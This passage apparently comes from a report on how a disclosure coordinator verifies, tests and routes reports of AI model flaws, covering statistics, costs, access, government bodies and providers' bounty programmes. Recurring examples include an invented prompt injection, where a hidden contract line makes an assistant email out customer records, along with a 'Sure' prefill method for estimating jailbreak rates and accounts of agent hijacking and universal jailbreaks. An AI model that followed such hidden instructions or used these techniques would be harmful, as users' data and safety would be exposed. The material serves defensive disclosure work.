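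A two-sample test on harmless prompts can also miss the change that matters most. If the provider adds a filter that blocks only emails containing customer records, the assistant will name colours exactly as before. The coordinator should therefore include a few prompts close to the reported behaviour. A very large test, on the other hand, may detect trivial differences, such as those caused by server load. The coordinator can estimate normal variation by comparing two samples from the same week, when nothing is known to have changed.

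Newer methods are cheaper or more sensitive, but they often need access that providers have withdrawn. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which measured the fluctuations in GPT-4.1, describes a method that requests one output token and tracks the average log probability the model gives to each candidate. The method could detect a single step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. OpenAI does not provide log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can use this method on it.

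*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, because even a small change in the model can then change which one it outputs. But the method works best at low temperatures, which customers can't set on recent Claude models.

No test based on a model's text output alone is conclusive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Text-based methods worked poorly when the substitute was a compressed copy of the original, or when the provider swapped models on only some requests. A coordinator who finds no difference can report finding no evidence of a change, and give the size of the test.

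### Testing a claimed fix

Suppose that in November the provider in the invented case tells the coordinator that it has fixed the leak. The analyst runs the original contract 60 more times and sees no leaks. The formula for the number of runs a test needs, solved for p instead of n, gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs, p is about 4.9%, and for 300 runs about 1%. (The Wilson interval for the same 60 runs reaches 6% because it allows for error in both directions.)

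The coordinator also has its earlier result of 4 leaks in 60 runs. If the provider had changed nothing and the leak rate were the same across all 120 runs, all four leaks would fall in the first 60 about 6% of the time. Sixty clean runs are therefore weak evidence of a fix. With 300 clean runs, this chance drops below 0.1%.

Even then, the provider may only have blocked the contract the coordinator sent it. A filter that recognises one hidden sentence would produce 300 clean runs, but every other wording could still work. To check, the coordinator needs wordings the provider has never seen. In the coordinator's first test, the analyst ran five rewordings of the hidden line, 20 times each. The coordinator sent the provider the original and two of the rewordings, and withheld the other three.

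| Hidden line | Before the claimed fix | After the claimed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Two rewordings the provider received | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Three rewordings the coordinator kept back | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Harmless instruction to add an unusual word | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Here the provider has blocked the examples but left the flaw in place. The Wilson interval for the unseen wordings is about 5% to 20%, much the same as before. The coordinator should report this as a partial mitigation and keep the case open.

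After the test, the coordinator can give the provider the three remaining rewordings and write new ones for the next round. Otherwise, the provider could fairly object that it can't repair a flaw while the coordinator hides half the evidence.

The harmless instruction helps show how a fix works. If the unusual word had disappeared from the summaries, that would probably have meant the provider had started removing hidden text before it reached the model. This would fix the problem for white text on a white background, but the model might still follow the same instruction in a visible footnote, so the analyst should test that too. Because an assistant that refuses to open any contract will never leak a record, the analyst should also check that it still writes useful summaries.

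If the old snapshot is still available, the best test is to run both versions on the same day. If the old version still leaks and the new one doesn't, the repair is probably in the new version. If both have stopped leaking, the provider has more likely changed a filter or another part of the system that both versions share. Without the old snapshot, the coordinator can only compare results from different dates, and anything else that changed in between could explain the difference.

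This comparison also shows who remains at risk. Anthropic doesn't update the weights behind an existing model name, so any fix made by retraining has to appear under a new name. Companies whose products use the old model keep the flaw until they switch, unless Anthropic also adds a filter. A public advisory should therefore name the versions the coordinator tested, including those that still leak.

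A fix can also reach different platforms at different times. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the routing fault on 4 September 2025 and finished by 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's. A coordinator should test every access route it plans to mention, then test again a few weeks later in case an update has undone the fix.

### What to save on the day a report arrives

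Most of these comparisons depend on material from before the change, and nobody can recreate it afterwards. The coordinator should save the following on the first day, even if it hasn't decided whether to accept the case:

- **The exact model version.** Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the model name behind an alias. Where a provider offers nothing similar, the coordinator can keep the model name that comes back with each response.
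- **The reporter's original files**, with a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it lets anyone check later that the file is unchanged.
- **A first set of test runs.** Even 20 runs on the first day are worth having, with complete responses, request identifiers and times. They may turn out to be the only runs anyone outside the company does on that version.
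- **Answers to ordinary prompts**, for a later two-sample test.
- **Copies of the provider's public pages**, including its usage policy, changelog, status page and retirement dates, since it can edit any of them.

The coordinator should also ask the provider to preserve its own records of the reporter's session. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to an independent profile of its flagship model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If that is right, a session identifier that arrives five weeks after the session may no longer match any logs.

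These steps can come too late to reproduce a flaw, even if the report is true. The reporter may have waited two months before writing, or the provider may have retired the model while the report sat in a queue. Anthropic's postmortem names five models that were or may have been affected by its faults, and the company has since retired all five from its own API. A user who kept a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4 switching into Thai has an accurate record of behavior that outsiders can no longer reproduce through that API.

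The provider may not be able to reproduce the flaw either. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again, but the weights alone wouldn't recreate a fault caused by a misconfigured server. Anthropic's engineers tried and failed to reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 while all the models were still running. They removed the suspect code anyway because they thought it could have affected users.

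If the coordinator reproduced the flaw before the model changed, the report stays Valid, and the case record should give the dates and model versions on which the flaw appeared. If nobody tested in time, the coordinator has to judge the report on its credibility and any evidence in the provider's logs. It should record the flaw as "no longer testable", because "not reproduced" would suggest that someone had tested the same system and not seen the flaw. It can also run the reporter's files on the replacement model, which may have inherited the flaw.

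## What access, computing and staff the coordinator needs

In the invented case, the coordinator tested the leaking assistant through an ordinary paid account. That was enough to confirm the leak but not to explain it, and the provider could have closed the account during the test. Better access would answer more questions, but it is harder to get, and for many flaws the coordinator doesn't need it.

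### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What the coordinator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | The product shows the behaviour to an ordinary user | The model version, the hidden instructions and, without many conversations typed by hand, the success rate |
| Paid API | A success rate over many runs, with a known system prompt and known tools | Whether the chat product does the same, and whether an alias has moved |
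| API with a pinned snapshot and token probabilities | Two tests used the same weights, and how likely the model is to start a forbidden answer | The effect of filters and routing around the model |
| Test run by the provider, with logs | Which version and filters handled the reporter's session, and whether the flaw appears with a filter off | Whether the provider ran the test as it described |
| Full weights | An exactly repeatable result, and causes inside the model | How the provider's hosted product behaves |

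Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a model begins its answer to a forbidden request with "Sure" 3% of the time, an analyst who can only sample its answers needs 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the API returns the probability of each possible first token, the analyst can read the 3% from a single request.

That request doesn't show what follows "Sure". On an open model, the analyst can write "Sure" at the start of the answer and let the model continue from there. If 18 of 20 continuations contain the forbidden material, the estimated success rate by this route is:

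0.03 × 18/20 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Ordinary sampling would need about 6,500 runs to measure a rate of 2.7% as precisely as these 21 requests do. The estimate leaves out answers that open with a refusal and comply later, so the full rate could be higher. Many closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, don't return token probabilities, so a coordinator with a report about one of them has to use ordinary sampling.

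Full weights give an analyst the most control over a test, but other access is sometimes more useful. With the weights of the leaking assistant, she could repeat a leak exactly and look for its cause. She still wouldn't know whether the provider's filter stops the email before it reaches a stranger. If the dispute is about what happened to one user on one day, the provider's logs are more useful than the weights.

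For the leaking assistant, a paid API account is enough to mark the report Valid. The coordinator needs the provider's help mainly to explain a result, test a version the provider no longer offers, or find out how many users the flaw has affected.

### Permission to test

A coordinator's test script that sends the same malicious contract 60 times looks like an attack. It also arguably counts as both "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a provider's terms of service may forbid. Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

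The more immediate risk is an account ban. Suppose the assistant leaks in 4 of the first 30 runs and refuses in the next 30. The provider may have fixed the flaw, or an automatic system may have flagged the account and tightened its filters. The harmless controls can help distinguish the two, because a general restriction on the account would probably affect them too. Repeating the test from a second account would give better evidence, but opening one to get around a suspension may break the terms again.

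A safe harbour is a promise that protects researchers who follow agreed rules. In the version Longpre and Appel propose, the provider promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. The same group also wants a technical safe harbour against punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). A coordinator needs both, because a promise not to take legal action does not stop the provider's software from suspending an account.

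Providers currently offer something narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free API credit, which pays for the runs but doesn't by itself exempt anyone from the usage policy. Bounty programmes authorise attacks, but only on the listed products and under the programme's conditions. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5's biological safeguards put every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher seeking the prize might accept that, but a coordinator probably can't, because its job is to publish an advisory.

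American federal agencies have to offer more than this. Binding Operational Directive 20-01 requires each agency to publish a disclosure policy covering all its internet-accessible systems. According to CISA, the agency must commit in that policy to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. The directive doesn't apply to AI companies. They also don't have to follow *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that CISA published in July with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies.

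American law gives CISA broad authority to receive information about security vulnerabilities that relate to critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the statute defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The leaking assistant plausibly fits that definition, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice probably doesn't, since no security control has failed. The authority to receive reports doesn't by itself give CISA a right to test the provider's model.

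A coordinator can ask the provider for written permission that names the coordinator's accounts, the dates and the general kind of prompt. But if it asks only when a report arrives, it alerts the provider, which may change the system before the coordinator has measured anything. A standing agreement made in advance avoids this problem. It could also exempt the coordinator's accounts from bans while leaving the ordinary filters on, so that the tests still show what a customer would see.

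### What the tests cost

One might expect the computing to be too expensive for a public body. A fairly thorough test would use 10 wordings on 8 systems, with 60 runs of each combination, or 4,800 runs. If each run produces 2,000 output tokens and the provider charges $20 per million, the output costs:

4,800 × 2,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $192

The assumed price is a round number, and actual rates differ between models and change often. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At those rates, the total would be $96 and $240. Long intermediate reasoning raises the total, because providers generally bill it as output. At 20,000 tokens a run, the test would cost $1,920.

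Agents are more expensive, because the model usually reads the whole conversation again each time it uses a tool. An assistant that takes 20 steps and reads an average of 25,000 tokens at each one has read 500,000 tokens by the end of a run. At $4 per million input tokens, the input alone costs:

4,800 × 500,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $9,600

Much of that text is repeated, and several providers have charged about 10% of the usual price for input recently stored on their servers. If 90% of the tokens qualified for this discount, the bill would fall to $1,824.

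The coordinator can also pay for the test in stages, starting with sixty runs of the reporter's own input on one system. These cost $2.40 in output, or $120 in input for the long agent task. If the behaviour appears, the coordinator can decide whether to pay for testing the other wordings and systems.

A coordinator needs expensive hardware to host an open-weight model itself. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes (141 per processor), which leaves a little room for the text being processed. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Renting one for three days would cost $2,304, assuming a rate of $4 per processor per hour. The coordinator could halve the memory needed by storing each parameter in four bits, but compression can change the model's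 answers, so the coordinator would no longer be testing the same model as the one in the report.

Reading the answers can cost far more than producing them. A 2,000-token answer is roughly 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read all 4,800 answers. At $60 an hour, that would cost $28,800, or 150 times the cost of producing them. A judge model could read the same answers for about $40, but people would still have to label a sample to measure its errors. The leaking assistant case requires almost no reading.

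Computing is therefore not the main obstacle to checking a single report, but it could become one for a coordinator that ran the largest test on every report it received. A thousand long agent tests a year would cost $9.6 million at full price. By comparison, a House spending bill offered CISA $20 million to fill critical vacancies, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026).

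### Staff and caseload

Running such a test requires some people a coordinator doesn't traditionally hire. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AISIRT, the AI response team at the Software Engineering Institute, includes system administrators, network engineers, threat intelligence researchers, machine-learning practitioners and a team lead who can explain technical matters to the affected parties, and it calls in specialists when necessary. Checking a report about dangerous medical advice would require a clinician, and somebody on the team has to be able to calculate a confidence interval.

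In their 2024 talk about the team, McIlvenny and Touhill said that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and troubleshooting harder, and that the tools for identifying vulnerabilities were not yet adequate. They also said the team focuses on systems that defence and national security organisations use. So a flaw in a consumer chatbot may not be its first priority.

The number of available staff is hard to determine. CERT/CC's website names CISA as its sponsor, but there appears to be no public figure for how much of the sponsorship pays for disclosure work or how many analysts handle cases. Carnegie Mellon University does not say how many experts review FLARE-AI reports.

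CERT/CC's reliance on one sponsor, CISA, makes its position less secure. In May 2026, an industry source told Axios that CISA was "down resources" and lacked leadership, just as AI was making it easier to find flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) adds that a draft executive order would nonetheless give the agency a coordinating role in managing vulnerabilities. The anonymous remark is weak evidence about CERT/CC's own budget, but a coordinator can't easily plan to hire when its sponsor is short of money.

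In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) receives reports of flaws, and AIST, a national research institute, supports the analysis needed to verify each one. A coordinator elsewhere could also borrow technical staff instead of employing them. IPA hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute, so it already has AI evaluators in-house. But its official quarterly statistics sort reports into software products and websites, so readers can't tell which reports concern flaws in model behaviour.

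*2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity authority (RIA), reports that 6,487 vulnerabilities were published worldwide in 2015 and 48,176 in 2025. These are new entries in the public CVE list. Estonian analysts didn't have to handle most of them, so the figures measure the pressure on everyone more than the caseload of one national team. Comparable official figures for staff and budget, which would show how many cases each analyst carries, are hard to find for either country.

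The flow of CVEs has since grown faster than specialists expected. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

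News of the June update often included the claim that CVEs were running 46% above forecast. That comparison can mislead because Jerry Gamblin, one of the two people behind the update, uses a lower annual projection of 43,757 as the baseline in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. His revised total of 65,632 is only about 10% above the February median.

The revised forecast soon proved far too low. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. At the same average pace, the year would end with between 112,000 and 115,000 CVEs, close to the top of FIRST's original interval. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a year-end forecast of 96,000, which both counts had already passed.

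It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that Josh Bressers, who runs coordinated disclosure at VulnCheck, attributes most of it to AI-assisted research. Gamblin traced the excess up to April almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly scaled up, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) names changes in reporting as a cause alongside AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI systems, so nobody can simply count the other AI-found flaws.

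Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Monthly CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's researchers also counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. This total covers programs that serve models or connect them to tools, so it is not a count of model flaws. Many entries are familiar errors, such as an API that lets anyone in without a password. Some attacks on these programs begin with a prompt injection, however, so software flaws and model flaws are not always clearly separate.

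CERT/CC and the Japanese and Estonian bodies appear not to have published figures on how many reports about model behaviour they receive, reproduce or reject. CVE counts can't replace these figures because Google's researchers note that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier, and a provider can change a hosted chatbot in the same way.

A coordinator can still plan staffing from the hours its own cases take. If an AI case takes 30 hours of staff work, one analyst with 1,600 working hours a year can handle about 53 of them and nothing else. Some of that time goes to routine steps that are harder when the flaw is in a model, such as checking that a report is new. Bean describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, which handles cases for CISA, do this by looking for existing CVEs and old cases. Two jailbreaks can exploit the same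 weakness without sharing any words, so this search may find nothing even when the laboratory has seen the flaw before.

### Bodies that could test on a coordinator's behalf

Some governments already employ people who evaluate advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (part of the British science ministry) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST) both test models under agreements with the companies. These agreements can include access to unreleased models and to versions with weaker safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get.

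In September 2025, OpenAI gave an example of what this access makes possible. CAISI staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, they could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The government team got most of what a coordinator wants: a test of a commercial AI system, a measured success rate and a repair.

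But neither body appears to have a public procedure for coordinators to submit a report and request a test. Their access also depends on the provider's goodwill, and a company that disputes a flaw has little reason to grant it. The British institute does give away Inspect, its software for running and scoring model tests, which a coordinator could use instead of writing its own.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Since 2 August 2026,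 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is the strongest access that any of these bodies has, though the law limits it to the Act's purposes. A coordinator can send evidence to the Office but can't require an evaluation. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider, and an independent panel of scientists can raise an alert about a systemic risk. An assistant that leaks a customer record in 4 of 60 runs may have a real flaw that doesn't qualify for either a complaint or an alert. The Office is more likely to be useful when the same flaw affects many products and the provider won't cooperate.

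| Body | Source of its access | What a coordinator could expect |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with providers | Free testing software, and perhaps informal help |
| CAISI | Agreements with providers | Perhaps informal help, especially on security flaws |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand access | An evaluation only if the case fits the Act's purposes |
| Proposed Disclosure Coordination Center | None in the proposal | Routing of reports and management of embargoes |

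In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a centre that would receive reports of AI flaws and pass them to everyone affected, including data providers, model developers, hosting services and app developers. For sensitive flaws, it would set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it. The proposal does not give the centre a laboratory or privileged access to models, so someone else would have to reproduce any disputed flaw.

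In April 2025, the group was discussing a pilot with partners and planned a prototype website for standard reports. FLARE-AI now provides the website. The centre, with staff to manage embargoes, still appears to be a proposal.

### The American clearinghouse

The United States has meanwhile set up a different kind of clearinghouse. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, telling agencies to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities within 30 days, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Participation is voluntary. A White House official said it aimed to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, validate the findings, and have government and industry engineers fix the flaws, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

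The Gold Eagle clearinghouse uses AI to help find and sort vulnerabilities in software, but its stated purpose does not cover model flaws such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order assigns it officials from the Treasury, the defence and homeland security departments, the NSA, CISA and the office of the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's model evaluators work, is not on Steptoe's list. The order handles access to unreleased models separately, through a framework that the National Law Review describes as voluntary.

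Gold Eagle still matters to CERT/CC because some of the reports it receives are passed on to CERT/CC. The system validates reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that CISA tells reporters to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure.

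When the Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run its daily operations. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By August, experts were calling the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

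Legal protection for participants was also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, the act covers sharing information, monitoring networks and deploying defences, so it might not protect a coordinator whose test broke an AI provider's terms of service.

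On 28 October, Jay Gazlay, then acting head of vulnerability management at CISA, said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them on arrival. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* also quotes his standard for acting on a case: "I need to see proof." He was talking about software, where an AI tool can often produce the proof by running the attack on a copy of the program. If even a small share of those cases reaches the analysts who also review FLARE-AI reports, vague reports about chatbots will compete for their time with software reports that include a working demonstration. A reporter who includes 20 logged runs and a clear criterion gives the analyst similar evidence, which the coordinator can check for a few dollars.

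## Reaching someone at the provider who can act

A coordinator that has confirmed a flaw still has to get the evidence to someone who can fix it. For the leaking assistant, that could be the team that trains the model, the team that runs its filters or the team that built its email tool. The obvious place to start is the provider's security address, but many companies don't accept reports about model behaviour there.

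### What AI companies publish about reporting flaws

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors invite outside reports. The paper is a later version of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, so the two count as one piece of evidence. They took the vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories that the market research firm Gartner publishes for corporate buyers. They counted each vendor once, under its most important product, so they classed a vendor that sold both a foundation model and a coding assistant as a model provider.

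The researchers looked for a reporting channel in security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), on bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked each company's own site. They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, and 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. The remaining 21 companies gave only an address or other contact.

That left 168 sets of documents, which the researchers sorted under 15 headings such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. The team split the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). One of them then labelled the rest.

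| Group | Companies | How they treat reports about AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage them and explain the rules, 29 add AI products or flaw types to an ordinary policy, and 8 offer a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | They accept reports but publish no rules of their own on AI flaws; 49 use a bounty platform whose form has a category for them |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel that the researchers could find, and 7 refuse AI reports |

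Companies were least willing to accept hallucinations and jailbreaks. Hallucinations were in scope in only 1 of 7 mentions (14%, though the paper also gives 17%), and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 mentions and out of scope in 12. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and unauthorised access to data in all 9. These counts are so small that one company changing its mind can shift a percentage substantially.

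The pattern suggests describing a flaw by the harm it causes. A coordinator could accurately call the leaking assistant "a prompt injection" or "a way for an outsider to obtain customer records", but the second names a harm that companies nearly always accept reports about. In explaining their exclusions, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, and five objected that it couldn't be reproduced. The coordinator should therefore put the leaked dummy record and the count of 4 in 60 at the top of its first message.

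The 36% figure is a poor guide to the leading model developers. Only 8% of the model providers in the sample had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws or products. Among vendors of data science platforms, 68% had no channel. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but a percentage for the whole group doesn't show what any one of them accepts.

The study also looked at published rules, which may differ from what staff do with a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no rules on AI flaws but still fixed one that let a prompt injection run code. And the rules change quickly. Piao and colleagues tracked them until August 2025 and listed OpenAI among the companies with a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI opened its public safety bounty in March 2026.

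### What four providers accept

| Provider | Where security flaws go | Where flaws in model behaviour go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bugcrowd or a direct email address | A public bounty for hijacked agents and some other harms; a private programme for biological jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | HackerOne | Email for jailbreaks and other safety problems; a private programme for biological jailbreaks and an open one for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 |
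| Google | Its AI reward programme | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models | Its bug bounty | Jailbreaks and content problems are outside the bounty |

OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between the two programmes, so a coordinator that picks the wrong one may not have to start again. The leaking assistant does not meet the safety bounty's 50% reproduction rule, but the report is still worth sending because OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

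OpenAI's public programme does not accept ordinary jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The private programme covers only universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions.

A coordinator could easily start with the wrong reporting channel at Anthropic. The company's security.txt file lists a HackerOne form and links to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which excludes problems with prompts and responses. Under that policy, jailbreaks should go to an email address beginning "usersafety". The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 list a different address, beginning "modelbugbounty". Neither document identifies which team reads which mailbox, so the coordinator should write to both and ask who is responsible for the case.

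Under the same bounty rules, researchers are asked not to share details of a flaw with any third party until Anthropic gives written permission. Read literally, "third party" includes a coordinator. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, also requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They can't discuss even a repaired jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. A coordinator should ask every reporter early whether they have already submitted the flaw somewhere, and on what terms.

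Anthropic also runs a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. It requires no NDA and lets researchers tell other affected companies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They suspect Anthropic opened it because of pressure from the American government, which had reportedly cut off access to the model days after its launch.

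Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems from its AI reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It asks people to report problems with content through the product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, the thumbs-down button produced no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a method of attack, so neither would suit a coordinator with 60 logged runs.

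Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively encourage AI reports, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Both can be true, because a company can welcome reports of stolen data or model weights and still refuse reports about what its chatbot says. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta's policy also excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could rule out a flaw that appears in 7% of runs.

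Even a report sent to a dedicated address may not reach a person. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts, which most people who report flaws don't have, to draw AI companies' attention to findings.

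Their article is an opinion piece by two people with an interest in better treatment for researchers. It slightly overstates the case when it argues that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two email addresses are open to anybody and have no such restriction on subject. But even one unanswered email is reason enough for a coordinator not to assume that somebody is reading the mail sent to a published address.

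### What the British agencies advise

In their 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute examined how far ordinary disclosure practice can help with "safeguard bypasses", attacks that get around a model's protections. The post builds on the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, which advises organisations to signpost their reporting process clearly so that finders can report flaws to them directly.

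The agencies broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that developers define the scope clearly and address known weaknesses before launch. They also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. A unique ID would serve the same purpose as a session identifier. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, Google's thumbs-down button gives the reporter nothing to refer back to.

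The agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable work, and that opening a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, summarises their advice that developers should have mature security and disclosure processes before opening one, because otherwise they might mishandle the reports. A coordinator can cite these principles when it asks a provider for a better channel, but they are only recommendations.

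The post left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is used and how companies should work together on an attack that transfers from one model to another.

### When several companies share a model

Suppose a small software company sells a contract-reading assistant to law firms. The assistant uses an open-weight model that a second company has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data, and a cloud company hosts it. A hidden line in a contract makes the assistant email out a client's records. Four companies could plausibly receive the report:

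- The software company can remove the email tool or make the assistant ask before it sends anything.
- The company that fine-tuned the model can retrain it.
- The original developer can fix the next release, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.
- The cloud company can add a filter, if its customer wants one.

The coordinator should usually write to the software company first, because its customers are at risk, it can act fastest, and it knows which model it uses. The coordinator can then run the same contract, with the same tools, on the original model and on the fine-tuned one. If both leak, the weakness probably came from the original, and the coordinator should notify that model's developer and look for other products that use it. If only the fine-tuned version leaks, the extra training is the more likely cause. If neither leaks, that suggests the problem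 is in the software company's own prompt or code.

The coordinator may not be able to see who supplies a closed model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or name the supplier and direct people to its policy. Otherwise, a report can go back and forth between the two companies. Anthropic's policy excludes systems that other companies own, so its staff could reject a report about a law firm's assistant even if the assistant runs on Claude. The coordinator would have a stronger case if it reproduced the leak through Anthropic's own API.

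If a customer reaches the model through a reseller, such as a cloud platform, the reseller may hold the logs and run its own filters, but only the original provider can change the weights. The coordinator should then send each company the evidence it can use, including the reporter's session identifier for whichever company holds the logs.

Some attacks work on models from competing companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs at a single vendor, and says disclosure programmes must now account for fine-tuned copies that nobody controls. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected company. This works badly for researchers under an NDA because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether current agreements allow participants to warn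 a second company.

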